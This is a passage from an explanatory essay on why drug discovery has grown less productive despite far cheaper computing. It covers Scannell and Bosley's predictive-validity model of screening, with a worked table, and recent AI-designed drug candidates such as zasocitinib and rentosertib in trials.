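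If a dollar bought twice as much arithmetic every 2.3 years, as the estimates cited by Lohn and Musser suggest, computing became about 70 million times cheaper over the same period. Other tools also improved. According to Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year by the end of the 1990s as at the start of the 1980s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. *Drug development crisis linked to bad technology choices, experts argue* (Medical Xpress, 2016), a press release about their paper, calls this contrast a puzzle.

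The decline described by Eroom's law might have been even steeper without cheaper computing, because other things may have got harder at the same time. Regulators came to demand more evidence, and every good drug makes the next one harder to sell. Scannell and his co-authors call the second obstacle the "better than the Beatles" problem: new songs would struggle to find buyers if people never tired of the old ones and could get them for almost nothing. Still, the record rules out the simple view that drug output rises with the amount of computing a dollar buys.

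Scannell and Bosley propose that the decline occurred because companies have used up the diseases for which they had good tests. This is more specific than the common explanation that researchers have already found the easy drugs. They object that the common explanation is often circular, since the only sign that the remaining drugs are hard to find is that companies find fewer of them.

### Better tests and bigger searches

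Every step of drug discovery relies on a cheap test to predict the result of a more expensive one. A docking score predicts binding in a test tube, binding predicts an effect in animals, and an effect in animals predicts one in patients. Scannell and Bosley call the strength of this link predictive validity and measure it by the correlation ρ between a compound's score in a test, Y, and how well it would eventually do in people, R. They assume that both follow a bell curve. A company keeps the compounds with a score above some threshold y, and those with a true value above r succeed. The share of chosen compounds that succeed is

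share = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y)

Testing more compounds lets the company set a higher threshold. If it tests 10,000 for each one it keeps, it keeps only the top 0.01%. The table applies the formula to a collection in which one compound in 100 would succeed.

| Correlation with results in people | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 1 million | Top 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
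| 0.3 | 12% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 35% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 57% | 74% |

A company that tests 10,000 compounds with a correlation of 0.4 succeeds with 21% of its choices. Raising the correlation to 0.5 helps as much as testing 100 times as many compounds. If the correlation drops to 0.3 while the company tests 100 times as many, only 19% of its choices succeed. With a correlation of 0.1, even a 10,000-fold increase in testing barely helps.

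Few researchers would notice a change of 0.1 in the correlation, because they can't give patients the hundreds of experimental compounds needed to measure it. They can easily count the compounds they test, and Scannell and Bosley suspect that managers have therefore favoured fast tests over accurate ones.

Extra tests don't always help. Suppose, in the model, that a tenth of compounds pass each test and a tenth would succeed. Finding one success then takes 14 compounds with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the true result, but 70 with three tests in a row whose correlations with one another and with the true result are all 0.6. A second test can even lower the share of successes if it mostly repeats the first and is a poor predictor of results in patients. A calculation may therefore add nothing even if it agrees well with laboratory binding tests.

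Scannell and Bosley use the model to explain Eroom's law. Diseases with good tests soon get good drugs, so companies have less reason to work on them and move to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where animal tests are poor predictors of results in patients. The average quality of the tests in use then falls, even if no individual test gets worse. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors often tried new compounds directly on patients, which was slow but predicted results in people very well. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues restated the case in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), warning that a screen unrelated to usefulness in humans probably misdirects researchers.

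The model shows that a small loss of validity could have cancelled huge gains in speed, but it doesn't establish that this happened. Nobody has measured the average correlation in 1950 or 2010, and Scannell and Bosley present its decline as a hypothesis. The model also assumes that a test predicts equally well at every score. In docking, the very highest scores are less reliable because errors in the scoring formula inflate the scores of some molecules. Mailhot and colleagues find such false positives beyond about the top one in a million, so enlarging a real search can help even less than the table suggests.

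### Whether earlier computing was too weak

A defender of the fifth premise can fairly object to judging today's methods by Eroom's law, because computers may have been too slow for the useful methods during the period it describes. Its data end in 2010, about when simulations first reached a millisecond, and searches through more than 100 million compounds and accurate structure prediction came later. But the objection assumes that these methods only become useful above some threshold of computing power, which computers had not reached even after computing became 70 million times cheaper. The docking results show gradual improvement instead of the sudden jump a threshold would produce.

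Another possible reply is that companies spent their computing on poor predictors. Scannell and Bosley's point would largely stand, but computing would still be important, because more of it can make predictions more accurate as well as more numerous. Predictions from a leading free energy program had a correlation of 0.78 with measured binding (see the section on learned models). Docking is usually much less accurate, so replacing it with free energy calculations could raise the correlation by far more than 0.1.

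Cheaper computing helps researchers find compounds that bind to a protein more than it helps them find drugs that work in patients. If a calculation predicts success in patients only by predicting binding, its correlation with success is its correlation with binding multiplied by binding's correlation with success. Suppose that docking has a correlation of 0.6 with binding, and binding has a correlation of 0.3 with success in patients. Docking then has a correlation of 0.18 with success, and about 5% of the top 1 in 10,000 compounds would succeed. A perfect prediction of binding would raise the correlation to 0.3 and the success rate to 12%, while docking 100 times as many compounds would raise the success rate only to 7%. Free computing would therefore help most if researchers used it to make predictions more accurate. Even then, no calculation of binding could have a correlation with success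 above 0.3, a limit that depends on whether blocking the protein treats the disease.

Researchers need data from people to improve predictive validity, which is how well a test's results predict a drug's effects in patients. Scannell and Bosley report that drug approvals picked up from about 2012. They credit tests that match patients with particular cancers and rare genetic diseases to drugs that act on the cause. Cheap DNA sequencing, and the computing needed to analyse it, presumably helped. Computing can improve predictive validity where someone has collected the right measurements. However, Scannell, writing alone for the OECD, expected AI to have only a modest effect on drug discovery in the near term.

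### AI-designed drugs in trials

Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* reports that AI has cut some early stages of discovery from years to months. Trials give mixed evidence that better computing has led to better candidates. In a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) had passed phase I, well above the usual rate, but only four of ten had passed phase II, which is about average.

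This pattern fits the argument about predictive validity. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and computers can help chemists design such molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. But the sample is so small that four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Companies also have a reason to call their successful drugs AI-discovered.

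The most advanced example, zasocitinib, owes more to physics than to AI. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger used free energy calculations to design the drug, which blocks the protein TYK2. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that it had met its main goals in two phase III trials in psoriasis. Computing seems to have helped produce a very selective molecule, but the choice of target was much less risky because American regulators had already approved another TYK2 drug for psoriasis in 2022.

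Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a harder test because the company used AI to choose the target as well as design the molecule. Its phase II trial, published in 2025, treated 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The trial was mainly designed to test safety, so a larger trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real.

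Other candidates have failed. Recursion used machine learning on images of cells to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. The company dropped the drug in May 2025, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of a benefit.

Even a valuable improvement would take a long time to show up in trial statistics. To reliably detect a rise in the clinical success rate from 10% to 12%, researchers would need to follow nearly 4,000 candidates chosen with the new methods and as many chosen without them. If the methods doubled the rate to 20%, about 200 in each group would be enough.
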